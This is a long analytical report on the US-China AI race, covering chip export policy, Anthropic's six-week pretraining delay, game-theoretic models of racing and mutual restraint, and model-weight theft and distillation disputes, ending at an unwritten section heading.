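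Beliefs about AI explain much of the change in US policy on selling chips to China. Officials under Biden worried that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever had it first would dominate for good. If they were right, selling advanced chips to China would give a rival the input it most lacks. Several of Trump's advisers disagreed. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". If he is right, selling chips to China can help the US win. Among companies, Anthropic pushed for strict controls and Nvidia pushed against them.

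A structural realist would reply that these are disagreements about means, since both administrations wanted the United States to stay ahead and neither allowed China to buy the best chips. That is fair, but it narrows what international structure can explain. Structure may explain why every American government wants a lead over China, but no one could have used it in 2025 to predict whether Washington would sell the H200.

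The tightening of November 2026 fits both accounts. It came twelve days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could have been a reaction to China's progress. But it also followed a scandal at Nvidia, and by then Bessent and the Commerce Secretary had voiced different views on chip restrictions.

China's response to the H200 chip offers a clue to its aims. Bessent said Chinese buyers had placed few orders because they were trying to build a domestic supply of chips. A government trying to reach AGI as soon as possible would presumably have bought all it could get. However, a government preparing for a long rivalry would also want to stop depending on American suppliers. Bessent also had a reason to play down the sales, because he was defending the administration's chip policy.

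### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the company wanted time to secure the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision.

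Amodei's views combine the two sides of the dispute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that how dangerous AI turns out to be depends largely on "the choices made by the people who build it". He also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

The delay is some evidence for choice, because the company with the highest-scoring public model slowed down although no law required it and no rival had agreed to do the same. But the delay may have set Anthropic back very little, which would make it weaker evidence. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect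 is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities until 14 days after training it. Lifland expects this to matter more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four if Anthropic kept to the rule throughout the period of fastest progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent support for Lifland's. In their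 simulation, researchers spend the waiting period working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

The structural reply is that a company under competitive pressure can delay only when it loses little by doing so. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to stop development if its safety measures fell behind. *The AI Race* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that neither companies nor countries could easily slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow down together. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the heads of OpenAI,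 xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day.

People who would slow down together but not alone are responding to incentives, and changing one person's mind would achieve little. But Anthropic's nearest competitors are American. Amodei says that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and puts their lead over Chinese models at up to 6 to 12 months. Congress could ease the pressure between American companies by law without Beijing's consent, at least while the lead over China lasted. That part of the race comes from the market and American politics rather than from international anarchy.

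### Evidence that would separate the two views

The speed of AI development doesn't show whether states race because of their strategic position or because of their leaders' beliefs and choices. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes between many people building AI very fast and a situation in which going fast is each player's best selfish move. People can rush because they have misjudged their situation. Separating the two explanations requires cases in which a state's position changes while its leaders' beliefs stay the same, or the other way round.

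Changes of government in Washington provide some evidence on whether structure or beliefs drive policy. If structure does, a new president who faces the same gap with China should act much as the last one did, and policy should change when the gap does. If beliefs do, policy should change with the officials. The chip controls fit the second pattern better, at least in the means used. No recent administration has tested whether the aim of staying ahead would change as well.

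In China, the most informative change would be an end to the chip shortage. If Beijing had plenty of compute and still put most of it into factories, hospitals and offices, its present restraint would look like a choice. Signs of a sprint would include the state pooling compute or spending heavily on a single project, or leading researchers no longer publishing. Belfield recommends watching for evidence of this kind. Even a Chinese sprint would be ambiguous if it began just after an American one, because it would fit both a security dilemma and a self-fulfilling story. Records of what Chinese leaders believed at the time could help distinguish the two.

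A longer American delay would provide more evidence than a six-week one. If a leading company or the whole country held back for six months and Chinese developers used the time to pull ahead, the fear of slowing down alone would have been justified. If they slowed down too, because they had been learning from American models or because their government took the chance to hold back as well, the fear would have been at least partly mistaken.

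Finally, leaders may keep racing even after they learn that a rival is not. In 1961, American officials found out that the missile gap did not exist, but the missile programme continued. Good evidence that China was not racing towards AGI might likewise leave American policy unchanged if companies, budgets and campaign promises had come to depend on the race.

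## Game models of an AI race

What a government would gain or lose by holding back in an AI race depends on what its rival does, whether the pressure to race comes from international structure or from leaders' beliefs. Game theory is the mathematics of such decisions. A modeller lists the players and their options, gives each player a number (the payoff) for how much it values each outcome, and looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Players can be stuck in an equilibrium even when they would all prefer a different outcome.

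### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

Suppose two states can each race or hold back. There are four possible outcomes, and how the states rank them determines which game they are playing.

| Game | Each state's ranking, from best to worst | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Race alone, both hold back, both race, hold back alone | Both race |
| **Stag hunt** | Both hold back, race alone, both race, hold back alone | Both hold back, or both race |
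| **Chicken** | Race alone, both hold back, hold back alone, both race | One races and the other holds back |

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for each state whatever the other does. Both therefore race, and both end up worse off than if both had held back. Each would gain by breaking a promise to hold back, so an agreement needs a way to detect and punish cheating.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one can leave to catch a hare. A state that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat in this game. But if it doubts the rival, it will race to avoid being left behind, so cooperation depends heavily on reassurance.

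In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other until one swerves. In an AI race modeled this way, the worst outcome for each state is that both race, so a state that was sure its rival would race would give way. Each state is therefore tempted to look as if it will never give way.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. If one state wins the race, it gets 100 and the other gets 20. If they tie, each gets 60. In a disaster, each state gets no prize and loses D. The chance of disaster is 20 percent if either state races and 2 percent if neither does. A state's expected payoff is the chance of avoiding disaster times its prize, minus the chance of disaster times D.

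| What happens | Expected payoff to the state | At D = 100 | At D = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2D = 80 − 0.2D | 60 | 40 |
| Both hold back | 0.98 × 60 − 0.02D = 58.8 − 0.02D | 56.8 | 54.8 |
| Both race | 0.8 × 60 − 0.2D = 48 − 0.2D | 28 | 8 |
| It holds back alone | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2D = 16 − 0.2D | −4 | −24 |

At D = 100 this is a prisoner's dilemma. As D grows, the payoff from racing alone falls ten times as fast as the payoff from mutual restraint. The two are equal when 80 − 0.2D = 58.8 − 0.02D, or D is about 118, and above that the game is a stag hunt.

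A state in the stag hunt still has to judge whether its rival will hold back. At D = 200, holding back rather than racing leaves it 54.8 − 40 = 14.8 better off if the rival also holds back, and 8 − (−24) = 32 worse off if the rival races. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the state should hold back only when 14.8p is at least 32(1 − p), which requires p to be at least 32/46.8, or about 68 percent. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint could therefore end up racing because each is only 60 percent sure that the other will hold back. A greater fear of disaster lowers the threshold, to 39 percent at D = 400.

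Below D = 118, trust alone does not help, but inspections can. At D = 100, a state that secretly races while its rival holds back gets 60 instead of 56.8, a gain of 3.2. Suppose that both states race if inspectors catch it, so that it gets 28 instead of 60. With a chance q of detection, cheating is worth 60 − 32q on average. This falls to 56.8 when q is 10 percent, so even quite poor inspections would remove the gain from cheating. Inspections would have to be better if the states feared disaster less. At D = 50, the gain from cheating is 12.2, and cancelling it requires a 38 percent chance of detection.

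This assumes that inspectors catch the cheat before it builds a lead. If they caught it late and it kept an advantage worth 16 points, it would get 44 points after detection instead of 28, and the necessary chance of detection at D = 100 would double to 20 percent.

The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If the chance of disaster rose to 40 percent when both states raced, each would get 0.6 × 60 − 0.4D = 36 − 0.4D. At D = 110, racing alone would then be worth 58, mutual restraint 56.6, holding back alone −6 and racing together −8. These payoffs make a game of chicken. Above D = 118, each state would hold back whether or not the other raced.

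### Giving up safety for speed

Real developers can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and many later papers build on its model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

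A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows both capabilities. The leader is ahead by a gap Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the laggard has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, so it must set its own safety below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the laggard expects s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile only if

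s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, the gap divided by the enmity, or full safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity. If it were any more careful, the laggard would overtake it. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Cutting enmity to 0.5 doubles the safety level to 0.6. Anything that narrows the gap, including theft of the leader's models, makes the leader less careful.

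### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare three settings that differ in what the teams know. In each, every team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. Safety is at most 1. The table gives their results for two teams, with an example in which enmity is 1 and µ is 2.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster in the example |
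|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | µ/2e | 0% |
| Only its own capability, x | x/(1 + e) | 33% |
| Both capabilities | Δ/e | 42% |

A team that knows nothing cannot tell when lowering its safety level would win it the race. If it lowers safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the reduction divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But it had an even chance of winning anyway, and in that case the reduction only makes its AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss are equal when se/µ = 1/2, which gives the safety level in the first row.

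A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. The winner is then dangerous only if both teams are weak, which is unlikely when µ is large. When both capabilities are public, even two very strong teams cut corners if they are close in capability, which happens more often than both being weak. But disaster can also be more likely when each team knows only its own capability. With enmity and µ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent in that case and 67 percent when both capabilities are public.

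In the model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead lets a state with a lower score win some of the time. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is usually stronger, so public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, except when a small lead almost guarantees winning.

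Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a wider gap between rivals lowers the risk if they are mildly hostile but raises it if they are very hostile. In the 2022 version, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

This is not an argument against inspections themselves, because Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are but cannot make an agreement for inspectors to check. In the worked example, inspectors only had to find out whether a state was cheating. An agreement might therefore be safer if inspectors could confirm compliance without revealing exactly how close the two sides are in capability.

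### When racing and restraint can both last

A race unfolds over years, and each side can respond to what it sees the other do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is below the maximum. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk stays the same or rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety research. The firms can race, or they can "pace" by advancing no faster than safety research.

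Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If both switch from pacing to racing, they advance faster by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm slows down while the other races anyway, it gives up more, (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress hurts it in either case. These two amounts are the boundaries between three outcomes:

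- If the hazard of racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- If it lies between the two amounts, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

For example, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh calculate the hazard here as an average based on how the danger grows during a race. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing.

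The middle case resembles a stag hunt. Both firms earn more by pacing together, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In the low-hazard case, the firms earn more by racing together, so they face no dilemma. The public might disagree, because the only cost of a disaster in the model is the firms' lost profits. Pacing also has to start early enough. Two equally capable firms that are already too far ahead of safety research prefer to keep racing, because waiting for it to catch up would cost them too much.

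Cheating is pointless in this basic version because a rival sees it at once and can respond. Real developers have internal models that outsiders have not seen, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a firm's progress becomes visible. During that delay, a cheating firm can gain a lasting lead. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed, a six-month delay gives the firm a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. Pacing survives any delay when the hazard is high, but never survives when the hazard is low. In between, if the hazard also has a low enough ceiling, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. This result supports letting outside evaluators see models before release.

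Trust matters as well as speed of detection. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper from July by the same two economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms whose decision to stop is permanent. It finds that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point. If firms find out too slowly, racing forever can become an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. The paper also lets each firm suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. In a simplified case where both firms would rather stop together from the start, enough suspicion makes every equilibrium end in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can make things worse at first, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

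Both papers assume that the firms agree on how dangerous the technology is, but the United States and China may not agree. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also assumes that a pause gives safety research more time but never more staff or chips. The economists think their results might apply to the two countries, but the players in their models are companies that want profit, while a government would also consider military power and its own citizens' lives.

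### Whether a worse disaster deters a race

In the worked example, a large enough D turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the disaster makes no difference once a race is under way. Two states are about to deploy AGI. Deployment costs the first one an investment I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the other state gets a share S. Otherwise both suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are:

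- **First to deploy:** (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Second:** SπV − (1 − π)D

The payoffs from going first and going second both contain the same disaster term, (1 − π)D, which cancels out when a state compares them. A state will therefore want to go first once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which depends on D. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

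For example, if S = 0, π = 0.8 and I = 10, a state wants to go first once V exceeds 12.5. Deployment is worthwhile only if V exceeds 62.5 when D is 200, or 112.5 when D is 400. A worse disaster therefore widens the suicide region without deterring any state from going first.

The same cancellation occurs in the worked example when the rival races. Racing is then worth 32 more than holding back, whatever the value of D. D did matter when the rival held back, but Tan leaves that case out because the model compares only first and second place and has no outcome in which nobody deploys. Tan contrasts the result with a RAND model in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan explains that RAND's players choose before the race begins, while in the newer model the rival's acceleration is a given. The result therefore applies to a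 government that is sure its rival will deploy regardless of what the government does. As of December 2026, there is little public evidence that China is racing to AGI, so Tan's model fits a possible final sprint better than the current situation.

Tan also shows how good intentions can speed up a race. If a state believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, it has an extra reason to go first, equal to D times the difference between the two chances of success. If D is 200 and the state estimates its own chance at 85 percent and its rival's at 75 percent, that reason is worth 20. In this case, a worse disaster makes the state hurry more. Both states can believe their own AGI would be safer, although they cannot both be right.

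### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause for maximum safety, so it includes the case in which both pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of disaster. Without a disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a disaster, each state loses C. The more capable state is more likely to win, but luck also plays a part.

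In this model, C measures how bad a disaster is relative to how good a safe victory is. When two equally capable states compete for a winner's advantage (W) of 1 and luck plays little part, both race if C is below about 1.6. A moratorium can last only above that threshold. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt, where each will pause if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. The first threshold falls to about 0.8 if W is 0.7 instead of 1, or if luck plays a larger part.

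The thresholds change when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because cutting corners gives the laggard its best chance to overtake. A moratorium in this case also requires the laggard to fear disaster too, or to expect to lose less by coming second.

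In the model's formulas, one state still wins and gets superintelligence safely even when both pause. A moratorium in this model is slow and careful development, which is much easier to accept than giving up the technology. The model also has only one round, so neither state can watch the other and respond.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would make a moratorium more likely. They point to open letters by researchers, American opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the international summits that followed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of their evidence concerns Western scientists and voters, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders weigh the danger. Even Roussel and colleagues think there is currently limited room for a moratorium.

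### How much faster a race goes

While the earlier models show when a race occurs, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much difference a race makes. In its model, three laboratories compete from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. All three share the same safety outcome, good or bad, but only one wins the commercial prize. Gan compares this race with an industry in which a common rule sets the share of compute every laboratory spends on making its models more capable.

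| | Share of compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three laboratories race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **One slows down alone** | 0.06% for that laboratory, 35% for its rivals | Differs between them | 57% |
| **Common rule, delay of up to a year** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| **Common rule, no limit on delay** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

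In Gan's model of a race among three laboratories, each counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, because the other two bear the rest, but it keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner. Gan finds that a laboratory deciding alone will accept another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much danger as the three would require if they decided together. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves 27 percent of what a rule covering all three would.

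Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project rather than deriving them from the model. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research, then adjusted how strongly the prize rewards speed until the model matched both figures. The model's contribution is its estimate of the common rule's effect. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The large reduction therefore does not depend on the most pessimistic starting figure, but it does depend on the assumption that extra months of safety research make AI much safer. The best rule would also stop nearly all capability research for almost six years. The version with a one-year limit is closer to what a government might accept, but it leaves nearly even odds of catastrophe.

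More spending on safety is only a partial substitute for slowing down. If every laboratory had to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent, because the laboratories would use some of the added safety to race faster. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to have little effect on speed. Six American companies signed the accord in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI.

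In theory, the race would end if all the laboratories immediately published every discovery about capabilities. None could get ahead, and they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Publishing the weights of a finished model, as Moonshot and DeepSeek do, shares much less, because the developer can keep its methods private and has a head start until release.

All three laboratories in the model could be under one government, but a common rule for American companies would leave Chinese developers free to continue. The second row of the table may therefore be a better guide than the fourth to what the United States could achieve alone, though only a rough one, because Chinese developers have much less compute and depend partly on American progress.

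### What the models cannot settle

Modellers choose the payoffs, and small changes to them can change the game. In the worked example, where racing carried a 20 percent chance of disaster, the prisoner's dilemma became a stag hunt at a D of about 118. At a 10 percent chance, D would have to reach 390, and at 5 percent about 1,200. At 75 percent, the game would be a stag hunt even if a disaster did no harm beyond the loss of the prize. Published estimates span this range. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent, as well as the 75 percent in the AI Futures Project's scenario. These figures describe different events over different periods, so modellers can't simply put them into a model.

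The two governments may also disagree about the payoffs. Suppose that, in the original example, one puts D at 200 and the other at 100. The less worried state gains by racing whatever its rival does. The more worried one would prefer that both hold back, but against a racing rival it gets 8 by racing and −24 by holding back, so it races too. The same thing happens if both put D at 200 but one cannot convince the other that it does. Talks about the dangers of AI could therefore matter even without producing any limits, if they changed what one side believed about the technology or its rival.

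States are also not single actors. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the American president's party is playing its own game, in which it has to win elections every four years. Restraint immediately reduces growth and jobs, while nobody can see the disasters it prevents. Companies have their own payoffs too, and they do not all push their government in the same direction, as the argument between Nvidia and Anthropic over chip sales shows.

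In a game model, "the United States holds back" is a single move. In practice, a president would have to want it, Congress or a federal agency might have to require it, and several competing companies would have to comply. China's government has more direct power over its companies, but they also compete with each other. Each government would therefore have to judge both what the other wants and whether the other can control its companies.

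## Model theft, espionage and distillation

A country that trails in AI can catch up partly by copying the leader, and American officials accuse China of doing this on a large scale. Their accusations often group together acts that differ in what the copier gains and whether they are illegal. In April 2026, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memo about Chinese campaigns to distil American models, which means training other models on their answers. Distillation does not require a break-in, because anyone with an account can collect a model's answers, but the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described the culprits as breaking into American networks.

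### Four ways to learn from a rival

| Act | What the taker gains | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| **Copying weights** | A finished model, ready to run, but not the methods that produced it | A crime if the developer has kept the weights secret |
| **Stealing research secrets** | Designs, code and know-how for building later models | A crime |
| **Distillation through ordinary access** | Some of the model's skills | Not illegal in itself, but often a breach of the provider's terms |
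| **Intelligence-gathering about progress** | Knowledge of how far the rival has got and what it plans | Often a crime in the country spied on, but states expect it of each other |

American law has two main offences for stolen trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison per count and economic espionage up to 15. Economic espionage also requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Both offences would very probably cover unpublished weights, but they don't apply to weights that developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek release for anyone to use. Prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models (Hsiao 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*).

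Distillation is mostly a matter of contract. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models. A customer who breaks these terms can lose the account or be sued, but the breach alone is not a crime. Lying about who is using the account could be more serious. US Commerce Department officials have told China that some of the activity might amount to intellectual property theft.

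Governments punish the spies they catch, but they rarely treat spying for national security as a reason to break off relations. In June 2015, after hackers took millions of personnel records from the US government, the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, called China the leading suspect and said that one had to "kind of salute" the Chinese for it. American officials were much angrier about hackers who stole from companies to help Chinese competitors.

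The four acts are easier to tell apart in theory than in a computer network. An intruder who wants to know when a laboratory will finish its next model may need the same access as one who wants to copy the model, and the victim may not learn the intruder's aim until the intruder has taken the files.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved the design of a supercomputer, not a model. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's custom AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one machine. During this period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and began founding another. He told potential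 investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft, as Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reported. In February 2025 they raised the theft counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage. Their evidence of a link to the Chinese state included his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he planned to help China catch up in computing infrastructure. Ding's lawyer said that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

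On 29 January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge thought the trial evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The seven convictions for trade secret theft stand, though Ding is appealing. He was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

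The US government punished Ding's associates without having to prove a link to Beijing. In October 2026, the State Department imposed sanctions on his company, Zhisuan, and on four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, an investor in Chinese start-ups. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer buy significant stakes in the five entities or significant amounts of their debt. The sanctions are based on the U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), which targets foreign persons who have engaged in significant theft of American trade secrets, whether or not they acted for a state.

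### How well laboratories protect their weights

As of early December 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights from its developer. The best-known loss of weights was a leak in 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no theft has occurred, because a thief can copy a model without removing the original and run the copy in private, and a company that notices has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

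In 2024, RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which ranks a laboratory's defences by the strongest attacker they would probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Attackers' budget |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| **2** | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Up to $10,000 |
| **3** | Criminal gangs and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| **4** | Routine operations by the leading state agencies | Up to $10 million |
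| **5** | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that no laboratory could then reach the fifth level, and that getting there would take years and help from governments.

Laboratories have strengthened their security since then, but they publish too little for outsiders to place them exactly on this scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new protections were meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not the most sophisticated state attackers. That is roughly RAND's third level. In November 2026, Amodei delayed Anthropic's next model, partly to protect its weights better. The delay of at least six weeks is very short compared with the years RAND expected it would take to reach the top level.

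Improvements in AI also make the scale harder to use. RAND defined its levels in 2024 by attackers' skill and money, but models that find software flaws now make that skill easier to obtain. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI rated about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. With such a model, a criminal gang might manage an operation that only a state agency could have carried out two years ago. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair their own flaws, so it isn't clear that attackers are gaining an advantage, but a laboratory that reached a given level in 2024 may no longer be as well protected.

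### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate the good answers. AsiaOne describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's models. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere.

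American companies began to publish figures on distillation in February 2026. Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had held 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made the US government's fullest accusation so far in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms of use.

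The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in itself. They object to the campaigns' scale, targeting of restricted capabilities and evasion of regional limits. They also believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, which is a weaker charge than saying it ordered or supported them.

The dates printed in the advisory cannot all be right. The agencies list models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released later versions of R1 and V3, which may explain part of the list. The inconsistency is a reason for caution about the advisory's more specific claims, but it does not undermine the general charge, which also rests on the companies' own reports.

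China had defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development two months earlier, at talks between regulators in Chengdu, according to a US official cited by AsiaOne. The Chinese side said it was open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents and found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheap enough for factories. The government documents do not tell companies to distil American models.

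The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and the three agencies call it the "critical core" of how the six companies develop their models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

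The published figures don't show how much Chinese models gain from training on the output of American ones. Training a frontier model takes trillions of tokens, so billions of tokens of American output can supply only a small part. But a few thousand good examples can matter a great deal late in training, when a model has already learned the language and is being trained to work through hard problems. Nobody has published a comparison of the same Chinese model trained with and without American output, which would measure the effect directly.

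The pattern of strengths in Chinese models fits distillation, but it also fits other explanations. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that software engineering was among the skills it copied from American models. K3 was excellent at front-end coding and poor at hacking, as one might expect if Moonshot could copy some skills but not others. But a company that put its own effort into coding first could have produced the same result.

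A better test is whether the gap grows when American companies make distillation harder, as the agencies urged them to in September. It should grow if distillation is the main reason for China's progress. By Raschka's measure, the gap shrank from 95 days when K3 came out in July to 64 days when K3.1 Pro came out in November. This is early evidence, though, since Moonshot could have collected much of its data before the advisory, and the American companies may not have managed to restrict access.

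The accusation may shape American policy whether or not it is right. Qian, a commentator quoted by the security professionals' association ASIS International, thinks such beliefs increasingly lead Washington to see competition with China as a question of national security more than of innovation.

### How copying changes the incentive to race

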